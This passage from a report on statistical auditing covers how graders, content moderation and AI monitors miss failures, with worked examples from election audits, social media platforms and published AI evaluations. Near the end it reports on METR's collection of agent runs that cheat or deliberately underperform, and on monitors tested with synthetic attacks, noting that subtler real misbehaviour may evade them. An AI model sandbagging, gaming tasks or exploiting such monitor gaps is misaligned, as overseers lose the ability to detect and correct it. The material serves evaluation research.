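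**The company controls the evidence.** Lindeman and Stark write that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. The company that makes the safety claim usually also keeps the log, runs the grader and draws the sample. Election audits offer a precedent for drawing the sample fairly. Before a 2011 audit in Merced County, California, the auditors posted their software's reading of every ballot online. Four people then each contributed two digits to the number that started the random selection. An AI company could give an outside party a digital fingerprint of its list of outputs and grader verdicts, and that party would then choose the random starting number. Nobody could then change the list undetected or pick a favourable sample, though outsiders would still have to check that the list was complete.

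### Weighted sampling in financial audits

Ballots all count equally, but a financial auditor cares more about an error in a large invoice than in a small one. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the election methods to this case. The auditor estimates the share of a company's reported money that is misstated, to within a chosen margin.

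1. Draw a transaction with a probability proportional to its reported value. If an AI system has scored how likely each transaction is to be wrong, use the value multiplied by the score.
2. Check the transaction by hand and weight the result by its share of the money divided by its chance of being drawn.
3. Update a bet against every possible value of the misstated share and discard the values whose bets have grown past the threshold.
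4. Stop when the remaining range is narrower than the chosen margin. Otherwise recalculate the probabilities for the transactions that are left and draw again.

The range stays valid even if the AI scores are wrong. Shekhar and colleagues also describe using the scores as predictions, which the manual checks then correct. The method measures how well the predictions match the checks and learns to ignore predictions that match poorly.

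An auditor of unflagged outputs could use this method with equal values and the grader's scores, and the estimate of missed failures would remain valid at any stopping point. When failures are rare, though, the upper bound falls more slowly under unequal sampling. Each bet has to be small enough that the stake can't fall below zero, whatever the next output is. A failure in a thinly sampled group counts for a lot, so the bets must be smaller. In the earlier example with three score bands, the most precise design gave the lowest band nearly twice the sampling weight of a uniform sample. The stake would then grow about half as fast during a clean run, so the run would have to be about twice as long.

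### When a judge's errors depend on what it reads

Stopping early is also useful for tests of AI agents, where each run can take an expert a long time to review. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) start from the problem that a model judge's error rates can vary from run to run. They cite an earlier analysis in which three judges read records of AI agents using websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third.

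Teams often measure a judge's error rates once, then use them in the Rogan–Gladen formula described earlier to correct every agent's results. This goes wrong when one agent produces longer runs than another. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents by Ameur and colleagues, the corrected success rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points. The method never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts, even with the judge's exact average error rates.

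Measuring the error rates separately for each kind of run requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups by length, task type and tool use. With 600 labelled runs, only about 21% of an agent's runs fell in groups with enough labelled successes and failures. With 4,800 labelled runs, about 80% did.

They recommend having people review a random sample of each agent's own runs and combining the reviews with the judge's verdicts in a doubly robust estimate like the one described earlier. In the comparison of four agents, this kept the error in the average estimate below 0.3 percentage points. Choosing the runs more cleverly brought little benefit, since the variance with uniform sampling was only about 8% above the lowest possible.

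Ameur and colleagues then add a confidence sequence, so that evaluators can look at the results as often as they like. They simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 runs each and recalculated the interval after every run. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for the confidence sequence. However, the confidence sequence was wider on average than the ordinary interval at the end of the audits.

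The guarantee requires a constant success rate and independently drawn tasks, so it doesn't cover an agent that the developer updates during the audit or tasks that resemble one another. Updates aren't a problem for an auditor who samples from a finished month's log, because the number of missed failures in the log can't change. An auditor who samples outputs as the system produces them should start a new confidence sequence after every update to the AI system or the grader. In the running example, the new sequence would start again at a score of 1 and need another 19,000 clean reviews to confirm the claim.

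## How social media platforms measure what slipped through

Social media companies have audited their own moderation for years, some of them every day. Their software and moderators remove posts that break the rules, and the companies then estimate how much violating content people saw anyway. Their usual measure is prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content. Statisticians use the word differently, to mean the base rate.

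Facebook calculates prevalence from a sample of views. Reviewers label the post behind each view according to the written rules, regardless of what the moderation system decided. A post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its number of views. Facebook compares this method to air quality testing, which measures the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe.

### Prevalence, elusion rate and miss rate

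Prevalence resembles an elusion rate, because a post gets no more views once the platform removes it. Suppose the grader in the running example blocks its 1,000 flagged outputs before anyone sees them, misses 200 failures, and every remaining output gets one view. Prevalence is then 200 out of 999,000 views, or 0.02%, the same as the elusion rate. If one of the missed outputs gets 10,000 views instead, prevalence rises to about 1%, although the grader has still missed 200 failures.

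Prevalence also includes violations that the platform caught late. Facebook lists four reasons people see violating content: someone detected it only after people had seen it, the review took time, the reviewer made a mistake, or nobody detected or reported it. The first two raise prevalence without raising the miss rate. A company could separate these late catches from misses by checking later whether it removed each violating post in the sample.

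Prevalence, like an elusion rate, can't give a miss rate by itself, because a sample of views leaves out posts that the platform blocks before anyone sees them.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, explain how to get recall by adding the number of removals:

recall = violating posts removed / (all posts × share of posts that violate).

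If 1,000 of a million posts (0.1%) violate the rules and the platform removes 800 of them, its recall is 80%. Calculating recall this way requires the share of all posts that violate the rules, including removed posts. Wei and colleagues cite Facebook's prevalence as if it were this share, but Facebook counts views. Converting between the two would require estimating how many views the removed posts would have had if they had stayed up.

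Platforms also publish a proactive rate, which is easy to mistake for recall. It is the share of removed content that the company's systems found before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) reports that its rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but acknowledges that the rate doesn't measure what it missed. YouTube (2021) similarly announced that its automated systems detected 94% of violating content, which can only mean 94% of the violating content that YouTube found.

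### Meta's figures

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* describes how the company measures violations on Facebook and Instagram. Meta draws random or stratified samples of views from the parts of the two platforms that account for more than 90% of all views. At least two people label each sampled post, and a third settles disagreements. For the rarest violations, Meta gives only an upper bound. In late 2021, for example, it estimated that "at most" 0.05% of views on Facebook were of terrorist propaganda. By the rule of three, a simple random sample of 6,000 views with no violations could support that bound.

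The latest figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026.

| Violating content | Share of views, last quarter of 2025 | Share of views, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

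Meta attributes the rise in violent content to real-world events. The ranges are narrow for such rare content. If they are 95% intervals, the 2026 range for nudity would require a simple random sample of about 1.2 million views, though stratified sampling can reduce that number.

Since late 2025, Meta has also published its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check a sample of the content the company acted on, just as an auditor would review flagged outputs. Precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Precision and prevalence together don't give a miss rate, because precision is a share of removed posts and prevalence is a share of views.

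### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube calls its version of prevalence the violative view rate. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how the company calculates it. A classifier scores videos for how likely they are to break the rules. YouTube sorts views into four score bands, plus a fifth for videos without a score, such as very recent uploads. It samples about 4,000 views a day and sends the videos to human raters. Each day it reallocates the sample among the bands, using violation rates from the previous 90 days.

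Barnett tested the design on an invented population in which 0.2% of views were violating. The daily estimate had a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to match it. Splitting the four score bands into eight reduced the error only to 0.052. The gain from stratification is smaller here than the sixfold reduction in the earlier three-band example, partly because the lowest band holds a fifth of the violations.

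Averaging a quarter's daily estimates makes the result much more precise. YouTube's rate for the first quarter of 2021 was 0.18%, give or take 0.01 percentage points. YouTube announced that year that the rate was more than 70% lower than in 2017.

The rate excludes spam and any livestream that YouTube has not converted to an ordinary video. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* warns that the rate will rise whenever the rules expand to cover a new kind of content. It rose slightly for this reason in early 2025, when YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling.

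### What the outside checks left out

Google commissioned and paid for Barnett's assessment. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, read internal documents, interviewed staff and found the sampling method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". He did not have access to the data or code, so he did not verify the figures. He also did not evaluate the classifier or the raters' accuracy. His conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, but that is the margin of error, and the rate in his table is 0.18%.

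Meta hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) to examine its controls over how it produced its enforcement figures, and its calculation of the figures for the last quarter of 2021. According to Meta's *CSER 02 Assessment Scope* (2022), the controls covered collecting, moving, combining and reporting the data. In May 2022, EY concluded that Meta's statements about the controls and the calculation were fair "in all material respects". It gave no opinion on how Meta identifies and labels violating content, or on Meta's description of its sampling method. It also cautioned that different acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results.

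Neither check tested whether reviewers had labelled the samples correctly. YouTube says its published interval doesn't account for the quality of its raters either. If raters wrongly marked 0.05% of harmless views as violating, they would add about 0.05 percentage points to the measured rate, five times the margin of error.

### When the reviewers change

Measured prevalence depends partly on how reviewers label the samples. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that prevalence had risen for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. It attributed this largely to better reviewer training and new workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. It gave the same explanation the next quarter, when measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Better training had also raised measured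 violent content on Facebook in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

If labelling explains the whole rise on Instagram and the new labels are right, reviewers had been overlooking about a third of the violations in their samples. If the newly trained reviewers mark too many posts as violations, the new figure is too high. Either way, people may have seen the same amount of nudity in both quarters.

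Meta has since changed the measurement again, using AI to help measure prevalence. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, announced that the next reports would reflect this change. The next enforcement report included the drop in nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but a labeller that overlooked more violations would also have lowered the figure, and Meta's summary doesn't separate the two effects. If the models used for enforcement and labelling are similar, they may also overlook the same violations, as in the earlier examples of correlated errors.

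A company can separate a real change from a change in labelling by having the old and new reviewers label the same sample for one period. An auditor who replaces expert reviewers with a model or rewrites the reviewers' instructions between two audits of a grader should do the same before comparing the results.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used a language model to measure prevalence every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues describe the system in enough detail for others to build one like it.

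1. List every post that had at least one view that day, with its number of views, C, and a risk score, s, from the company's safety models. A post without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median.
2. Give each post a priority, w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε). Pinterest sets both exponents, ν and γ, to 1, so the priority is roughly views times risk score. The small constant ε is a floor that keeps every post's chance of selection above zero.
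3. Draw posts with chances proportional to their priority. To do this without storing the full list, the program gives each post a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −ln(U)/w, and keeps the posts with the smallest results.
4. Have a language model read each sampled post alongside the policy and return a label, a short reason and its confidence.
5. Estimate prevalence as the sum of C × Y/p over the sample, divided by the sum of C/p. Y is 1 for a violating post and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance of drawing that post in a single draw.
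6. Calculate a 95% confidence interval, and check whether a few heavily weighted posts determine the result.

Dividing by p is the Hansen–Hurwitz method described earlier, and it corrects for oversampling risky posts. Apart from the small floor, the views cancel out, so a violating post with a risk score of 0.01 counts 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. Oversampling risky posts makes the weights this unequal, but it finds more violations. In three policy areas, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

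Dobi and colleagues tested different values of γ in a simulation. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the interval about 46% narrower, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the estimates. Outdated risk scores made the interval up to 63% wider but did not bias the estimate.

Pinterest typically labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy area, enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average. It also records where each sampled post's views came from, so the same sample gives separate estimates for different countries or parts of the app.

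Before Pinterest starts using a new measurement, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people, and the difference must fall within a set tolerance. People then check a random part of each day's sample, and staff regularly retest the model on new posts labelled by experts. When prevalence jumps, the model relabels the same posts, and experts examine the violations that affect the estimate most. Using a model also spares people from reading most of the harmful material. Outsiders can judge the method but not the results, because Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential.

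### Why false positives matter more than misses

When violations are rare, Dobi and colleagues argue, a labeller's false positives distort prevalence more than its misses do. If the labeller makes mistakes at the same rates on all posts,

measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence).

The table shows the result when the true prevalence is 0.1%.

| Labeller's false positive rate | Measured prevalence at 90% recall | Measured prevalence at 50% recall |
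|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 1.09% | 1.05% |

Misses can lower the estimate by at most the true prevalence, but false positives can make it many times too high. Pinterest therefore tunes its model's prompt to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level.

The argument depends on how the false positive rate compares with prevalence. In the table's first row, where false positives are a tenth as common as violations, lowering recall to 50% distorts the estimate more than the false positives do. At 90% recall, the two kinds of error cancel out there, so an accurate total doesn't prove that the labels are accurate.

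Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the model's bias is close to the smallest change the company wants to detect. Otherwise it reports the uncorrected figure, with an interval that accounts only for sampling error. To estimate the model's error rates, people check posts drawn the same way as the main sample, because the model may make more mistakes on widely seen or risky posts than on a convenient test set.

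### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues object that "accuracy" is vague enough to let each company choose the most flattering definition and test data. Taken literally, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The grader in the running example missed 800 failures and is still 99.9% accurate, while a grader that never flagged anything would be 99.84% accurate.

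The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. "Operationalizing content moderation 'accuracy' in the Digital Services Act" argues that this should mean precision and recall, since false alarms restrict users' freedom of expression and misses leave harmful content online. Estimating recall from random posts is expensive, so the paper recommends stratified sampling with a trained classifier and tries this method on part of Reddit.

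The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each automated system. Platforms must also report a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of views that went to violating content, and describe how they calculated their error rates. The optional indicators listed in the regulation include the miss rate and the false omission rate, which is another name for the elusion rate.

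However, it asks for recall "for automatically removed content". Recall also depends on the violations a system left up, so a sample of removed content alone can't measure it. The instructions for these figures don't set a sampling method, sample size or margin of error. Anyone comparing two platforms' recall therefore needs to know which content each one sampled and how many violations each sample contained.

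Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break the indicators down by official language. If one post in a thousand violates the rules, finding 100 violations in each of the 24 languages would require reviewing about 2.4 million random posts. Stratifying the sample by classifier score would reduce this number, but the classifier may be less reliable in languages with little training data.

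The first reports in the new format covered the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the reports from the eight largest social media platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents.

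They also examined the EU's public database of moderation decisions, to which the eight platforms sent about 630 million records for those six months. X sent almost none for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the whole period was 31 days. The database contains only actions the platforms took, so even complete, punctual records would not show how many violating posts the platforms missed.

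## What published audits of unflagged AI outputs have found

Published audits of AI graders are much smaller than the samples social media platforms review every day. Most cover fewer than 50 unflagged outputs, and few of those outputs came from a simple random draw.

### Agent runs presumed harmless

In October 2025, METR released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of AI agent runs on software and research tasks. METR wanted examples of agents cheating or deliberately underperforming that developers could use to test their monitors. It looked for them by searching its existing runs for suspicious keywords and anomalous scores, with some help from a model. People reviewed 2,690 runs and found one of the behaviours in 1,676 of them. METR presumed that the 8,229 unreviewed runs were harmless. Based on the reviewed runs, it expects that presumption to be wrong for about 6% of them.

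That 6% is an elusion rate, and it implies about 490 missed runs. Of the 1,676 caught runs, 1,505 were ones in which METR had instructed the model to misbehave. Only about 170 arose without prompting, so the searches would have missed roughly 74% of the unprompted cases.

This is an illustration, not a bound, because METR warns that the choice of runs to review was biased and that the label frequencies are not base rates. Reviewing a random sample of 500 of the 8,229 runs would give a bound. If reviewers found 30 wrong labels in that sample, the 95% lower and upper bounds on the miss rate would be about 67% and 79%.

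### Users who mistreat chatbots

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 1.5 million messages from a public site where people compare chatbots, looking for insults, threats and coercion aimed at a chatbot. They used two graders, a list of word patterns and the labels from OpenAI's moderation system, and at least one flagged 4.96% of messages. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither grader had flagged and found mistreatment in 4 of them (13.8%, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 30.6%).

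Zeng and colleagues call this a first bound on the detectors' "false-negative rate". But the 29 are unflagged messages, so 13.8% is an elusion rate. The study of AI agents' posts on Moltbook made the same mistake. The miss rate is far higher, because 13.8% of the roughly 1,424,000 unflagged messages is about 196,000 missed cases. The graders flagged about 74,000 messages, so they missed 73% of all cases even if every flag was correct. Many flags were wrong, however. After checking samples of a narrower set of flags, Zeng and colleagues put the genuine cases in it at 0.90% of all messages, or about 13,500, which gives a miss rate of 94%.

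The sample is too small and too clustered to support an exact bound. The researcher drew 300 unflagged messages but labelled only the first 29, all from the first of the dataset's files. Three of the four misses were templates for pressuring the chatbot, and people often copy such templates, so one file may contain an unusual number of them. Labelling all 300 would have narrowed the interval to about 10% to 18% if the share of misses had stayed the same. Even at the bottom of the published interval, with every flag counted as correct, the graders would have missed 51% of cases.

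### Rejected errors in clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 simulated consultations. A model proposed 13,678 possible errors in the notes, then discarded 7,780 based on its own importance ratings. A panel of models tried to refute the remaining 5,898 and upheld 618. Here, those 618 count as flagged and everything else as unflagged.

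Many of the proposed errors were omissions, meaning facts from the consultation that the note left out. The panel rejected 1,206 of these and upheld 78. To check the rejections, Fox and colleagues had one of the panel's own models reread 40 of them with the full note in view, so in many cases the model was checking its own verdict. It judged that the panel had wrongly rejected 3 of the 40. In another 10 (25%), the panel had rejected the omission because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

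An earlier pilot of 15 rejections had found none of that second kind. Finding none in 15 allows a true share of up to 18%, while 10 in 40 has an interval from 14% to 40%, so the two ranges barely overlap. Someone who had seen only the pilot might have ignored the category, but a doctor who doesn't find an allergy in the allergy section may well call that an omission, even if the note mentions it elsewhere. If the 40 were a simple random sample, counting only the 3 others would imply about 90 missed omissions and a miss rate of 54%. Counting all 13 would imply about 390 and a miss rate of 83%.

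A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), describes a physician's review of 10 of the 40. The physician, a co-author of both papers, did not see the model's verdicts and found no wrongly rejected omissions, but gave no answer on two. The paper gives an upper bound of 25.9% on the share wrongly rejected. If that share of all 1,206 rejections were wrong, the model would have missed about 312 omissions, a miss rate of 80%.

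Fox and colleagues did not choose the physician's 10 cases at random either. They included all 3 that the model had called wrong, which makes the result more reassuring than a random 10 would be. But in 8 of the 10 cases, the physician saw only part of the note and couldn't check whether a fact appeared elsewhere in it.

A different review of the panel's rejections had nearly the opposite result. The panel had rejected 1,697 possible errors of all kinds that it had rated highly important. The same physician read a random 9 of these, this time with the full note and transcript, and judged all 9 to be genuine errors. A clinician with no other role in the study judged another 4 and found them all genuine. Nine out of nine gives a lower bound of 72% on the share of these rejections that were wrong. That is about 1,200 errors, twice as many as the panel upheld, so the panel would have missed at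 least two thirds of the errors put to it.

That conclusion depends on the clinicians' willingness to reject false claims, which the review barely tested. They accepted 45 of the 46 claimed errors they read in these two sittings, and Fox and colleagues had not included any claims known to be false. The number of misses found also depends on the standard used to judge the claims. When the same model reviewed 1,295 of them, it upheld 9.3% when told to refute whatever it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. An auditor who applies the second standard to a panel that used the first will find many misses.

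Nobody audited the 7,780 possible errors that the importance rating removed before the panel saw them. They make up 57% of all the proposals, so even a perfect audit of the panel's rejections would not give a miss rate for the whole process.

### Checks on model judges

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether models notice answers that contradict their sources. They changed a fact in the source passages, had three models answer questions from the changed text, and had the same models judge the answers against the original passages. A person later reviewed 31 answers that a judge had not flagged and found no missed errors. Using the rule of three, the paper puts the upper bound on the rate of missed errors at about 10%.

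The bound covers only some of the unflagged answers. One of the three models could see what had been changed and had labelled each answer by whether it repeated the changed fact. The 31 came from the answers it had cleared. The judges gave 1,110 "no error" verdicts in the main analysis, and by those labels, 232 of them (21%) were for answers that did repeat the changed fact. The reviewer read 9 of these and confirmed 6 as misses. Selvam and Ghosh also limited how many cases they took from each type of answer, and they describe the review as a way to understand the judges' apparent false alarms, not to estimate how common errors are.

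*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether each security flaw reported by a tool matched a known vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security independently labelled 50 random reports without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. In the other two, the judge had rejected a real match.

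Even with 96% agreement, the judge's miss rate depends on how many of the 50 reports were real matches. The judge missed 20% of the real matches if there were 10, and 5% if there were 40. The researchers also checked every match the judge had accepted across the whole study and found only one mistake. Like any review of flagged outputs, this check measured precision.

### How many audits bound the miss rate

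The table lists these reviews along with two audits from earlier in the report, of Moltbook posts and of the mental health chatbot Ash.

| Audit | Outputs at issue | Reviewed | Misses found | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, agent runs | 8,229 presumed harmless | a biased selection | 6% expected | none |
| Zeng and colleagues, messages to chatbots | 1.4 million unflagged | 29, from one file | 4 | none |
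| Fox and colleagues, omissions reread by a model | 1,206 rejected | 40 | 3, or 13 under a broader standard | none |
| Fox and colleagues, omissions read by a physician | the 40 above | 10, not at random | 0 | none |
| Fox and colleagues, important errors | 1,697 rejected | 9 and 4 | 9 and 4 | none, but a lower bound of about two thirds |
| Selvam and Ghosh, judged answers | 878 unflagged and cleared by a label | 31, not at random | 0 | none |
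| *LLM-based Code Auditing*, matches to known flaws | all reports, accepted or rejected | 50 | 2 | none from the agreement rate alone |
| Luo and colleagues, Moltbook posts | 33,480 unflagged | 361 | 6 | about 13% |
| Stamatis and colleagues, Ash | all conversations | 600 | 0 of 6 failures | about 39% |

Only two of the nine reviews support an upper bound on the miss rate. Luo and colleagues sampled at random and checked enough flagged posts to estimate how many disclosures the model caught. Stamatis and colleagues also sampled at random, but their bound is loose because it is based on only six cases. Both bounds assume that the human reviewers made no mistakes. The table omits Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts because its summary mentions no random sample of the transcripts the searches cleared.

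### Tests with planted failures

Companies more often test their monitors on failures they have planted or constructed. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic check the monitors on their internal agents with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might cause. These tests measure how often a monitor catches failures like the planted ones, but they can't measure how many other failures real traffic contains or how many of those the monitor misses.

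GovAI, a research organisation, criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks get through later filters to a human reviewer. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* partly answers this criticism with the tests of the second stage, which lost most of the true failures in two cases. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

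*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a similar check at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education. The company runs 21 model judges, and it found that even a 1% false positive rate overwhelmed its analysts and made the rare real failures hard to find. It adjusted the judges to flag fewer outputs, then used a pool of severe failures to check that they still caught the worst cases. That pool would not show how many milder failures the judges had stopped flagging.

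Planted failures are often easier to spot than real ones. On the human-reviewed part of MALT, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. But about nine in ten of those bad runs came from a model that METR had told to misbehave. The model often mentioned its instructions in its reasoning, so METR used another model to edit those mentions out. METR says the prompted examples are often obvious and real agents might be subtler.

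Fox and colleagues had a related difficulty in the companion paper, where they removed known facts from clinical notes to see whether judges would notice. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and a panel of models rejected 55 of the results, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Clinical notes often repeat facts, so a test made only of complete omissions leaves out a common and harder case, where a fact is missing from one place but restated elsewhere. The two best methods caught 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, but both failed in that harder case. The score thresholds used to get those figures also did not carry over to the commercial scribes' notes.

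Planted failures need far fewer reviews than a random audit. If a company plants 100 and the grader flags 85, the 95% lower bound on the grader's recall for failures of that kind is about 78%. In the running example, showing a recall of 80% by random audit took 15,000 reviews that found no failures.

A small random audit can reveal that a test with planted failures overstates a grader's recall. Suppose a month's traffic contains 1,600 failures, only half of which resemble the planted ones. The grader catches 85% of that half and 10% of the rest, so it catches 760 in total and misses 840. Its true recall is under 50%, although its recall on the planted failures is 85%. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged outputs would contain two or more missed failures 72% of the time. If the grader had caught the same 760 failures with a true recall of 85%, it would have missed only about 134, and the sample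 would contain two or more of them just 6% of the time.
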